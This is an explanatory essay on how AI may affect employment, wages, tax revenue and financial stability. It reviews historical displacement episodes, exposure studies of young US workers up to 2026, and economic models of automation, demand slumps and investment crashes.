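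The original manufacturing workers became less likely than similar workers elsewhere to take a job in another area. By 2019 most of their employment gap had closed, but more of them were working outside manufacturing, often in industries that paid less. Only those who had started in the top third of earners had nearly caught up. Job counts for these areas alone don't show most of these changes.

Even a fairly gradual change can do lasting damage if the job losses are concentrated in a few places, as happened with China's exports, which took nearly two decades to reach their peak share of the US market. Slowing a change down helps less when displaced workers have no other jobs nearby.

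### British wages during early industrialisation

British wages during the industrial revolution are the usual example of workers waiting decades to benefit from new technology. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, estimates that output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 percent. Real wages did not grow from 1800 to 1830. Between 1840 and 1900 they rose 123 percent, faster than output per worker.

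In Allen's explanation, the new machinery raised the demand for capital, so the profit rate doubled and profits took a growing share of national income. Owners invested much of their profits, and by mid-century there was enough capital for wages to grow along with output. The task model produces a similar result when capital is scarce, but in Britain the shortage lasted for decades.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this. In newer data, output per worker rose about 38 percent from 1780 to 1840. Two other wage series show increases of 35 and 46.5 percent over the same years, which would leave little or no gap between output and wage growth. However, Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them to the series Allen used.

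Crafts also points out that calculating labour's share requires adjusting wages for the prices of what workers produced, not what they bought. British manufactures such as cotton cloth became much cheaper, while the cost of living fell less. On this basis, labour's share rose rather than fell, from 55.8 percent in 1800 to about 60 percent in 1860.

Living standards improved slowly on either account. By Crafts's figures, real earnings rose 11.6 percent in the 50 years to 1820 and output per worker rose 15.9 percent. He attributes the slow improvement to slow productivity growth and a population that was growing about three times as fast as before. If he is right, Britain is a poor guide to rapid technological change, because the change was not rapid. On Allen's account, Britain's experience shows how long a shortage of capital can hold wages down, but is little help in judging how long displaced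 workers need to find new jobs. Some trades fit the worry about displacement better. Tawil gives the example of hand-weavers, whose wages and employment fell sharply after the mechanised loom spread.

According to an AEI op-ed, Britain was not ready for such change, but rich countries now have the safety nets and education to cope with productivity growth of even 5 or 6 percent a year. Productivity grew about 3 percent a year during the internet boom. The China shock casts doubt on this view, because the United States already had those institutions and many of the affected workers still did badly.

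### How far the comparison with AI holds

Most of this evidence comes from manual workers in particular places. AI mainly affects office workers and professionals, who usually have more education and savings. Savings let people wait for a suitable job or pay for training, and education has helped displaced workers in the past. Five years after layoffs in Pennsylvania, workers displaced from finance and services earned $2,530 a year less than expected, while those from steel and other primary metals earned $11,200 less. Office work is also more geographically spread out than steelmaking, so fewer towns would lose most of their jobs at once.

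But education helped partly because other industries were hiring graduates. If AI reduces hiring in most office work at once, a degree will help less, and so will moving to another city. The manufacturing workers in Pennsylvania who found another manufacturing job lost about half as much as those who had to leave the sector. If AI affects most cognitive occupations together, more people will have to leave their sector and take the larger loss.

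The people Tawil calls "the patient" doubt that displacement will be fast. They expect firms to need decades to fit AI into their work, just as factories took more than forty years to reorganise around electricity. If the 10 million workers in the example lost their jobs over forty years, that would be 250,000 a year, a quarter of what the economy could absorb.

### Retirement and ordinary turnover

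Firms can also shrink without layoffs by not replacing people who retire or quit. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, cognitive workers quit at a rate that would leave an employer with about 7 percent fewer staff a year after it stopped hiring.

When jobs disappear more slowly, firms can make more of the cuts through turnover instead of layoffs. Suppose 400,000 of the 10 million workers in the example retire each year. If the jobs disappear over ten years, 4 million workers retire and firms lay off the other 6 million. If they disappear over four years, only 1.6 million retire and firms lay off 8.4 million.

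However, young people would have taken many of the jobs that retirees leave. If each retiree would have had one young replacement, and those young people now compete with displaced workers for the same million openings a year, the four-year schedule still leaves 6 million people waiting at the peak, some of them young. The total shrinks only if fewer people start work than retire.

New entrants can adapt more easily in some ways because they have not spent years building skills that are suddenly worth less. Autor and colleagues found that most of the fall in manufacturing jobs in the exposed areas came from young people not entering high-paying manufacturing industries. Their employment in high-paying industries outside manufacturing rose by about as much. They could find that work because those industries were hiring, which may not be true if AI affects many of them at once. People who start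 work in a recession tend to earn less for years afterwards, and most have few savings to live on while they search. Layoff figures exclude new entrants who can't find work, since they had no job to lose, so economists also watch entry-level hiring.

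## What employment data show by late 2026

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He has since restated the warning several times, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that could leave a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay. In May he was more hopeful, saying that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people will do the other 10 percent and get about ten times as much done. By June he was warning again that the technology might, by its nature, cause large and lasting job losses. The May 2025 statement is the easiest of these to test because it has figures and a deadline.

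The official US unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The rate fell that month because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by 1 million over the year. Even if that million were still looking for work, unemployment would be only about 4.6 percent, because the labour force is about 170 million people. To reach 10 percent by the end of the forecast period (May 2026 to May 2030), the official rate would have to rise by an average of 1.7 percentage points a year, a little more slowly than in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

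Layoffs are rare too. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that in early November, new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week over four weeks, the lowest on record. But hiring is also weak. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs call this a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market. It protects people who have jobs but makes a first job hard to find.

### Comparing occupations by exposure to AI

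Many things besides AI affect national unemployment, so researchers compare occupations. They rate each occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do or help with. Then they check whether employment has done worse in the most exposed occupations than in the others since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Many ratings start from O*NET, a US government catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. For one widely used measure, researchers used the language model GPT-4 to rate how susceptible each task was to automation by such models. Other measures count actual use. The Anthropic Economic Index, for example, estimates how many conversations with Claude concern each occupation's tasks, and whether users hand a task over or work through it with Claude.

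Exposure scores measure how much of an occupation's work AI could do, not whether it has displaced workers. AI may be able to draft an insurance clerk's letters, but her employer may not have bought it, or may have bought it and given her more claims to handle. Her occupation has the same exposure score in either case. Different measures also rank occupations differently. In a review of the research, Brookings, a Washington think tank, points out that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on use.

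A comparison between occupations can't detect an effect that is the same in all of them, and it can exaggerate an effect that differs between them. If 100 graduates who would have become claims clerks work in restaurants instead, the exposed group loses 100 jobs and the comparison group gains 100, so the gap widens by 200 even though only 100 people took a different job. Many exposed jobs are also office jobs that require a degree and allow remote work, so anything else that hurt such jobs after 2022 could look like an effect of AI.

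### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI affects employment comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2026).

| Group of workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
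|---|---|
| All workers | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | about +4% |
| Ages 35 to 49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Ages 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Ages 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |

For every 1,000 young people who worked in the more exposed occupations in November 2022, there were 890 in June 2026. If their numbers had grown as fast as those of young people in less exposed occupations, there would have been 1,100. The shortfall is 210 out of 1,100, or 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025.

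This is compatible with healthy employment overall because the group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the more exposed occupations in 2022. The missing jobs are therefore at most about 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of widespread displacement.

The shortfall comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young workers, rather than dismissing them to make way for AI. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, both in exposed occupations and elsewhere, but firms have cut hiring of young workers in exposed occupations by more.

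Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks over to Claude, and it did not fall in the same way where they mostly work with it. Among workers over 40, employment grew somewhat faster where people mostly work with Claude. This may be because AI can readily supply what textbooks and manuals teach, which is most of what a new graduate knows, but not what people learn on the job. The decline among young workers was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most, at about 19 percent in the most exposed fifth.

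ADP's clients are not typical of the whole economy, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a much smaller gap in a large Census Bureau survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but by only 2.2 points in the survey, a gap that could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services (23 and 21 points). They differ most in education, health and public administration, perhaps partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. Young people may also have found work at small or new firms that the ADP sample misses. So the gap looks real in white-collar industries, but applying the 19 percent figure to the whole country would probably overstate the gap.

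### Other signs of weak hiring

New graduates seem to be having trouble in other data too. According to *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, employment among graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 percent. Earnings fell partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

The largest estimate of missing jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, which a former US commerce secretary co-founded. In November 2026 they calculated that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have had if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added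 4.4 million jobs.

The 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million is an estimate that depends on the trend. If white-collar employment had grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019, for any reason, there would be no shortfall. Burning Glass and RAISE US caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. Job advertisements offer a more specific clue. In the year to June 2026, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 percent lower than usual in industries with widespread AI use, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

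Lichtenberg notes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects slower employment growth through 2034 for customer support staff, technical writers and data entry workers. This is a forecast, not a count of jobs already lost.

### Evidence of little or no effect

Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, measure how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. In *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, published by Brookings, they explain that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the most at-risk occupations should be shrinking. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), they found that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the change had begun before AI was in wide use. Their October 2026 analysis again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI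 as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). However, a drop in hiring of people in their early twenties would barely change the occupational mix of the whole workforce.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) tracks people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who are no longer studying. Its data come from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so Fairlie and Wu compare June, July and August 2026 with the same months of the four previous years.

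Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among young graduates in 2026. The rate also did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader measure did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the summer of 2026, when AI was used much more widely at work than before. It is weaker evidence against a slow decline since 2023, because three of the four comparison summers came after ChatGPT's release. The unemployment rate also doesn't count graduates who settle for shop work or go back to university because they can't find anything better.

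Anthropic's economists have found no rise in unemployment either. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published a first analysis in March 2026, and in July McCrory reported that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, relative to other workers. Lichtenberg writes that McCrory did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year. This contrasts with his chief executive's warnings, although a company that sells AI also benefits from reassuring people about their jobs. Anthropic, too, found tentative signs of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026).

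Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, to official employment records. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of these occupations. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when AI was far less capable.

A moderate fall in entry-level hiring, with little effect on anyone else so far, would fit nearly all of these results. Most of the studies that find no effect look at unemployment or at workers of all ages, while most of those that find one look at the hiring and employment of young people in particular occupations.

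The evidence on pay is harder to reconcile. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay had hardly diverged between more and less exposed occupations. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo report nearly the reverse. Using data on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, they found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percent lower in occupations with heavy Claude use, while employment was unaffected. The effect was largest among low earners, who had received unusually large raises just after the pandemic, so some of the slowdown may have been a return to normal. The ADP figures used by Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out bonuses, overtime and tips, so they could miss cuts to those kinds of pay.

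### Interest rates, the pandemic and other explanations

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to borrow and expand, so they hire less. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job advertisements in AI-exposed occupations started to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and they argue that the timing fits interest rates better than AI. Brookings notes that Morgan Frank and colleagues found much the same.

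But this explains the start of the decline better than the rest of it. The gap in the ADP data kept widening until mid-2026, well after interest rates had begun to fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates and for other differences. The table shows how far young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth after November 2022.

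| Differences between occupations taken into account | Gap at ages 22 to 25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three together | 8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference. But the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss part of the effect of higher rates on office work.

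The pandemic accounts for some of the fall. Hiring dropped sharply in 2020, but less in the more exposed occupations, where the rate at which people left their jobs also fell more. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations had risen 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The decline had erased the earlier gain by late 2022, and it then took relative employment about 17 points below its pre-pandemic level, which a return to normal would not explain.

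Remote work may also have hurt beginners, who learn less when they rarely meet experienced colleagues. Using online job profiles and advertisements, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for remote work removes much of the link between AI exposure and employment, though it removes little of the link in the ADP data. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do remotely.

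Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees makes the most difference, cutting the gap by half. With all three adjustments, the gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Whether to adjust for degrees depends on why graduates are struggling. If the cause is something other than AI, such as schooling they missed during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But if AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge people acquire at university, adjusting for degrees removes part of the effect researchers want to measure. The data can't yet settle this, so AI could account for most of the gap or very little of it.

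Company announcements are weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs because, as Brookings points out, an executive who freezes hiring would rather attribute the freeze to AI than admit to overhiring in 2021.

### Small effects, or the start of large ones

The data fit two different readings. In one, AI's effects on employment are modest and will stay that way. The labour economist Guy Berger judges that the average effect so far is very small. His *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026) reports that software developers' share of US employment rose over the past year, even though AI has changed their work considerably. He expects serious disruption in particular jobs, but spread over years and probably decades. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that as AI takes over the core of a job, the work of checking and supervising grows.

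The other reading is that employers stop hiring first and lay people off later. Goldman's economists expect another year of low hiring and few layoffs before displacement has a larger effect, and they think a recession would speed up displacement. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. If AI follows the same pattern, employment data from years without a recession will understate the eventual job losses. Joseph Briggs, also at Goldman, estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9 percent of workers, Lichtenberg reports.

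The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* uses current ADP data to track whether the gap is spreading to older workers. Among people aged 26 to 30, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations was 4.8 points behind the least exposed fifth by June 2026, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in this age group could also widen without further cuts, because people whom firms did not hire at 23 will be missing from the figures at 27.

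More layoffs of experienced staff in occupations exposed to AI would be a clearer sign of a larger effect. The ADP data show no such increase, although a study of California unemployment claims found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates. After the next recession, economists could also check whether exposed occupations recover as well as others.

To separate AI's effect from other explanations, researchers need to know which firms use it. They could then compare employment at those firms before and after adoption with employment at similar firms that didn't adopt it. Adopters may have been growing faster anyway, and some firms may stop hiring before they adopt AI, which is why the *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) from Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, follows both exposure and adoption. Researchers can't make this comparison with ADP's data because the firms in it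 are anonymous. Complete national employment records with ages and occupations would show whether the missing young workers found similar jobs at firms outside the ADP sample.

The shortfall among young workers grew by 4 percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026. At that rate, it would reach about 36 percent by May 2030. That would be a severe loss for people starting office careers, but less than the half that Amodei warned of. The decline would have to speed up for his forecast to come true.

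## Lasting wage losses, weak demand and financial losses

Even if workers displaced by AI quickly find new jobs, they may earn less permanently, or lose those jobs in a slump or a financial crash. AI still does too little of the economy's work for employment data to show how likely these outcomes are, so economists study them with models.

### Wages as AI approaches full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model an economy approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As AI improves, machines can do tasks that require more computing, and firms need people only for the tasks machines still can't do.

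Every product in this model needs all the tasks. If machines are plentiful, the tasks that only people can do hold up production, so employers bid up pay for them. If machines are scarce, displaced workers crowd into the few tasks left and pay falls. With Korinek and Suh's numbers:

output = 0.5 ÷ (s²/K + (1 − s)²/L)

Here s is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the amount of capital and L is the amount of labour. The wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour. The formula holds as long as there are enough machines for all the tasks they can do. When there are too few, people also do some of those tasks, and a worker earns only what it costs to rent a machine for the same work. The table starts from a wage of 100.

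| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with starting capital | Wage with twice the capital | Wage with four times the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (start) | 100 | 146 | 181 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 | 255 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 | 122 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 | 36 |

If machines can do 80 percent of tasks, the wage rises to 119 when the economy has doubled its capital but falls to 44 when it has added none. Once machines can do everything, extra capital no longer raises the wage, because an employer can always rent a machine instead. The figure of 36 follows from starting values that Korinek and Suh chose to match a labour share of 66 percent, and is not a forecast.

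They also simulate how quickly this could happen. If machines can do all tasks within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last tasks are automated, while output eventually grows 18 percent a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI takes over many tasks quickly but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse too, but start growing again around year nine, when the economy has built enough machines to make human work scarce. Automation that happens too fast can therefore lower wages even if it is never complete, as *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also explains.

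In one extension of the model, production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, and wages eventually fall even when automation is slow. In another, AI automates research as well, and technology improves so fast that pay rises again after the collapse. Korinek and Suh think both forces are plausible but do not combine them in one model.

### Pay tied to the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also assumes that AI becomes able to do all valuable work and that computing power grows without limit. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, separates work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and food, from work that growth doesn't require, perhaps hospitality or the arts. AI eventually does at least part of every kind of work that growth depends on. Some of the other work may remain entirely human, but people can't charge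 more for it than it would cost to automate.

If the computing power that could replace a clerk costs $25 an hour, for example, she can earn at most $25 an hour, however rich the economy becomes. Labour's share of income then shrinks as the stock of computing power grows. Labour receives at most half of income when that stock equals the amount needed to replace all workers, and at most 1 percent when it is 99 times that amount.

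Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers' total pay is at least as high as before AGI. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. If the rest of the economy paid them less than that, moving to the zone would raise total output, so the economy could not have been using its workers efficiently. The result covers only total pay, so some people could still lose a great deal.

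In Korinek and Suh's economy this escape fails, because the zone would need machines as well as people. At the start, of every 100 of output, 66 goes to wages and 34 to renting machines. After full automation the same machines would cost 108 to rent, more than everything the zone produces. Even with fewer machines, the zone could pay workers no more than the 36 in the table. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if production needs finite resources other than skill and computing power, though he expects AGI to make land and energy more plentiful. Labour's share would collapse under full automation in both papers, but their results for total pay differ because they make different assumptions about what else workers need to produce.

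### Comparative advantage and human service

One objection to both models is that people would keep well-paid work even if AI were better at everything, because an AI system busy with one task can't do another. The objection relies on comparative advantage, the principle economists use to explain why a rich country trades with a poor one. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a version in which people are like ants to AGI, small and weak but still possible trading partners.

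Comparative advantage leaves people with something to do but does not guarantee them a good wage. Suppose an hour of computing costs $10 and produces either 100 contract reviews or 10 lessons, while a person produces one review or one lesson an hour. AI can supply a review for 10 cents and a lesson for $1, so the person does best by teaching and earns $1 an hour. If computing were so scarce that an hour cost $300, she would earn $30 an hour. Restrepo makes the same point about trade, where a partner far larger than the other produces both goods and its costs set the prices.

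A better objection is that some customers want a human being. Restrepo replies that enough computing power could make up for the missing "human touch", and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI as skilled as the world's best therapists were available at any hour. He may be right where customers care about results, but if parishioners want a priest who shares their faith and their mortality, no amount of computing is a substitute. Pay for such work can rise with the income of those who buy it. If people always spent a fifth of national income on it, the labour share could not fall below a fifth.

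Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that wages would keep growing if there were enough of them, even when machines could do everything. But they doubt that all such jobs would last. Societies may find it hard to justify human judges once AI judges are clearly fairer, and customers may no longer be able to tell a robot from a person.

### Whether slower automation would protect wages

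In Korinek and Suh's model, slower automation helps wages only if automation would otherwise be very fast. If some tasks always remain for people and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow 2 percent a year in the long run. Wage growth peaks at 18 percent a year when machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks annually. It declines at faster rates of automation, and when machines take over more than 18 percent of the remaining tasks a year, capital can't accumulate fast enough and wages collapse. The growth rates are high because capital is very productive in the model, but the pattern suggests that slowing a very rapid transition could remove the risk of a wage collapse, while slowing a gradual one would cost workers money.

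If AI can eventually do everything, delaying its development only postpones the collapse in wages. Preventing it would take permanent limits on adoption. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that starts to hold back automation in year 14 of the 20-year scenario, and wages then keep growing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it loses almost all of what it could have produced. At that point, even a small part of the lost output would be worth more to workers than the wages the limits protect, if someone paid it to them.

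In Restrepo's model, if computing power is the scarce input, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If AI methods are the scarce input, firms automate each kind of work as soon as it becomes possible, and pay for the people who did it can drop suddenly. A government that slowed AI research while firms kept building data centres would therefore push the economy towards these sudden drops, whereas slowing data-centre construction would make the transition smoother.

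### Tax revenue and the ownership of capital

Governments in rich countries raise most of their revenue from pay, so a fall in labour's share of national income weakens their finances even when the economy grows. Suppose a government taxes pay at 25 percent and capital income at 10 percent. If the labour share is 60 percent, it collects 19 percent of national income. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, total pay hardly changes while capital income rises by 81 percent. The government's revenue rises by about 18 percent, but it falls to 17 percent of national income because national income grows faster. The government can still afford everything it bought before at the old prices, but it has more unemployed people to support and pays more for construction because builders' wages have risen by a third.

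Higher taxes on pay can't solve this for long. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that the most a tax on pay can raise, as a share of output, is

labour share ÷ (1 + e × labour share)

where e measures how strongly people cut their work when the tax takes more of their pay. If e is 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of output at a labour share of 60 percent, 18 percent at a labour share of 20 percent, and 5 percent at a labour share of 5 percent. Korinek and Lockwood note that revenue from pay could still rise in dollars if output grew enough.

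Korinek and Lockwood's main replacement is a tax on consumption, which also reaches people who live off their wealth. It discourages investment less than a tax on capital income does, because it takes the same share whether people spend now or later. US taxes amount to about a quarter of GDP. To raise that much from a single tax, the government would need to take about 31 percent of personal income or add 37.5 percent to the price of everything people buy. Because tax evasion limits how high a consumption tax can go, Korinek and Lockwood see a role for taxing capital income too. They would also tax profits beyond what investors need to make an investment worthwhile, such as monopoly profits.

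Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that governments have rebuilt their tax systems after earlier economic shifts, for example by introducing modern income taxes in the early twentieth century, but that they sometimes did so late. A government that needs ten years to replace its taxes would run short of money if the labour share fell sharply in four.

Income could also become concentrated among a small group of owners. Restrepo expects most of it to go to whoever owns computing power, and Korinek and Lockwood write that concentration could become extreme. Very high returns on computing equipment may be temporary, because, as Korinek and Suh show, they attract investment until the equipment earns no more than other capital. But if capital receives nearly all income, even ordinary returns would make its owners very rich compared with everyone else.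 Many people already own some capital, though often not much. More than 60 percent of Americans hold shares, according to Patterson and Thakker in *Will Artificial Intelligence Do More Harm Than Good for U.S. Growth?*, but a household with only $2,000 in a pension fund counts as a shareholder.

Korinek and Lockwood therefore discuss spreading ownership before the labour share falls, for instance through public investment funds that buy stakes in AI companies. Anthropic proposes investment accounts for all working-age adults as well as children, partly funded with shares in AI companies. It concedes that such accounts grow too slowly to make up for permanent job losses that come soon. At a return of 7 percent, an account that starts with $5,000 holds about $9,800 after ten years, enough to replace a $50,000 salary for less than three months.

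Delaying AI development or adoption only postpones these problems, as it does lower pay, unless legislators act in the meantime. They may not, because the need seems less urgent while taxes on pay still raise enough revenue.

### Whether layoffs could cause a slump in spending

In February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm, and Alap Shah published an essay written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI has worked as well as its makers hoped, but US unemployment is 10.2 percent and share prices have fallen 38 percent, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Citrini calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction" in its opening, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* quotes. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) partly blamed the essay for a fall in the market that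 week.

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, turns a similar argument into a formal model, which he describes as a stress test and not a forecast. The argument has five premises:

1. Firms replace workers with AI faster than new tasks appear, so total pay falls.
2. Workers spend more of each dollar they receive than owners do, so consumer spending falls.
3. Investment, exports and government spending do not make up the difference.
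4. Firms that lose sales cut costs by automating more, which lowers pay again.
5. Displaced workers default on their loans, so lenders lose money and lend less.

Total pay doesn't have to fall, as Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario shows, although their model leaves out weak demand. But in that scenario pay shifts from office workers to others, and Chen stresses that the people most exposed to AI spend a great deal. The top fifth of US earners account for between 47 and 65 percent of consumer spending, depending on the survey. However, people on lower pay tend to spend more of each extra dollar, so raises for builders and cooks would offset part of the lost spending.

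If $100 billion moves from pay to profits, and workers would have spent 90 percent of it but owners spend 40 percent, consumption falls by $50 billion. Chen's model makes this gap much larger by assuming that the two percentages add up to 100, so if workers spend 90 percent, owners spend only 10. He gives evidence that owners spend less than workers, but not that the percentages add up to 100.

Owners can also invest what they don't consume. If they put an extra $50 billion into data centres, factories and houses, total demand stays the same. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, makes this its central point in *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a reply to the Citrini essay. It adds that if measured output rises, somebody must be buying it under the rules of national accounting. Berger similarly asks what the extra output would be for in an economy with very fast growth and mass unemployment.

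The accounting argument works against one part of the Citrini essay, its "Ghost GDP". IBTimes UK's *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction* explains the term as output that benefits only the owners of computing power. Such output would be very unequally shared, but it would have buyers. The argument doesn't rule out an ordinary recession, in which firms could produce more than before but produce less because they lack buyers. That can happen if workers cut their spending this year and owners wait until next year to invest.

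Weak sales may then lead to further lost sales, but the losses don't necessarily grow without limit. If every dollar of lost sales reduces other people's spending by 50 cents, an initial loss of $50 billion grows to a total of $100 billion. Losses keep growing without limit only if each lost dollar leads to the loss of at least one more. Chen derives a speed of AI progress above which this happens, but the short proof in the paper doesn't support this threshold. Its condition for stability implies that a stronger tendency to automate when sales are weak makes the economy more stable, while Chen argues the opposite. Citadel Securities adds that the price of computing power would limit the losses in practice, because rapid automation raises that price and firms keep workers where computing costs more.

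Chen argues that lenders priced about $13 trillion of US mortgages and $2.5 trillion of private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) on the assumption that office workers' incomes would stay steady. If people who owe 5 percent of the mortgage debt defaulted and lenders lost 30 cents on each dollar of that debt, they would lose about $195 billion. Whether that turned into a crisis would depend on who held the loans and how much they had borrowed themselves.

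Central banks and governments can respond to a shortage of demand. Central banks can cut interest rates to encourage borrowing and investment, and they have more room to do so if AI is holding prices down. Rate cuts work less well when rates are already near zero, or if people without jobs can't borrow at any rate. Governments can then give money directly to households. These payments would be less likely to cause inflation than in most recessions, because AI would have raised what the economy can produce. Citadel Securities expects democracies to respond this way, and concludes that a lasting slump would require a combination of near-total replacement of workers, no government response and very little new investment. A slump of a year or two could happen under much milder conditions, because governments can be slow to act and new investment takes time to plan.

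Slower adoption would reduce this risk sooner than slower development would. It gives owners time to invest and displaced workers time to find jobs before their savings run out. In Chen's model, slow adoption also lets institutions adapt before the loop takes hold.

### A crash in AI investment

Investors in AI could lose large sums even without mass displacement of workers. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has warned of this repeatedly. In January 2026 it wrote that lower expectations of AI's effect on productivity could reduce investment and cause a sudden fall in share prices that spreads from AI companies to others. Such a fall could lower global growth by about 0.4 percentage points, according to eWeek's *AI Is Quietly Propping Up the Global Economy, IMF Says*.

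The April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) adds that even if AI delivers the expected productivity gains, investment and share prices could drop if competition reduces AI companies' profit margins. For example, a company might borrow $10 billion for a data centre, expecting to sell computing at $4 an hour. If a rival's better chips bring the price down to $1, hospitals and law firms get cheap AI, but the company's lenders may not get their money back.

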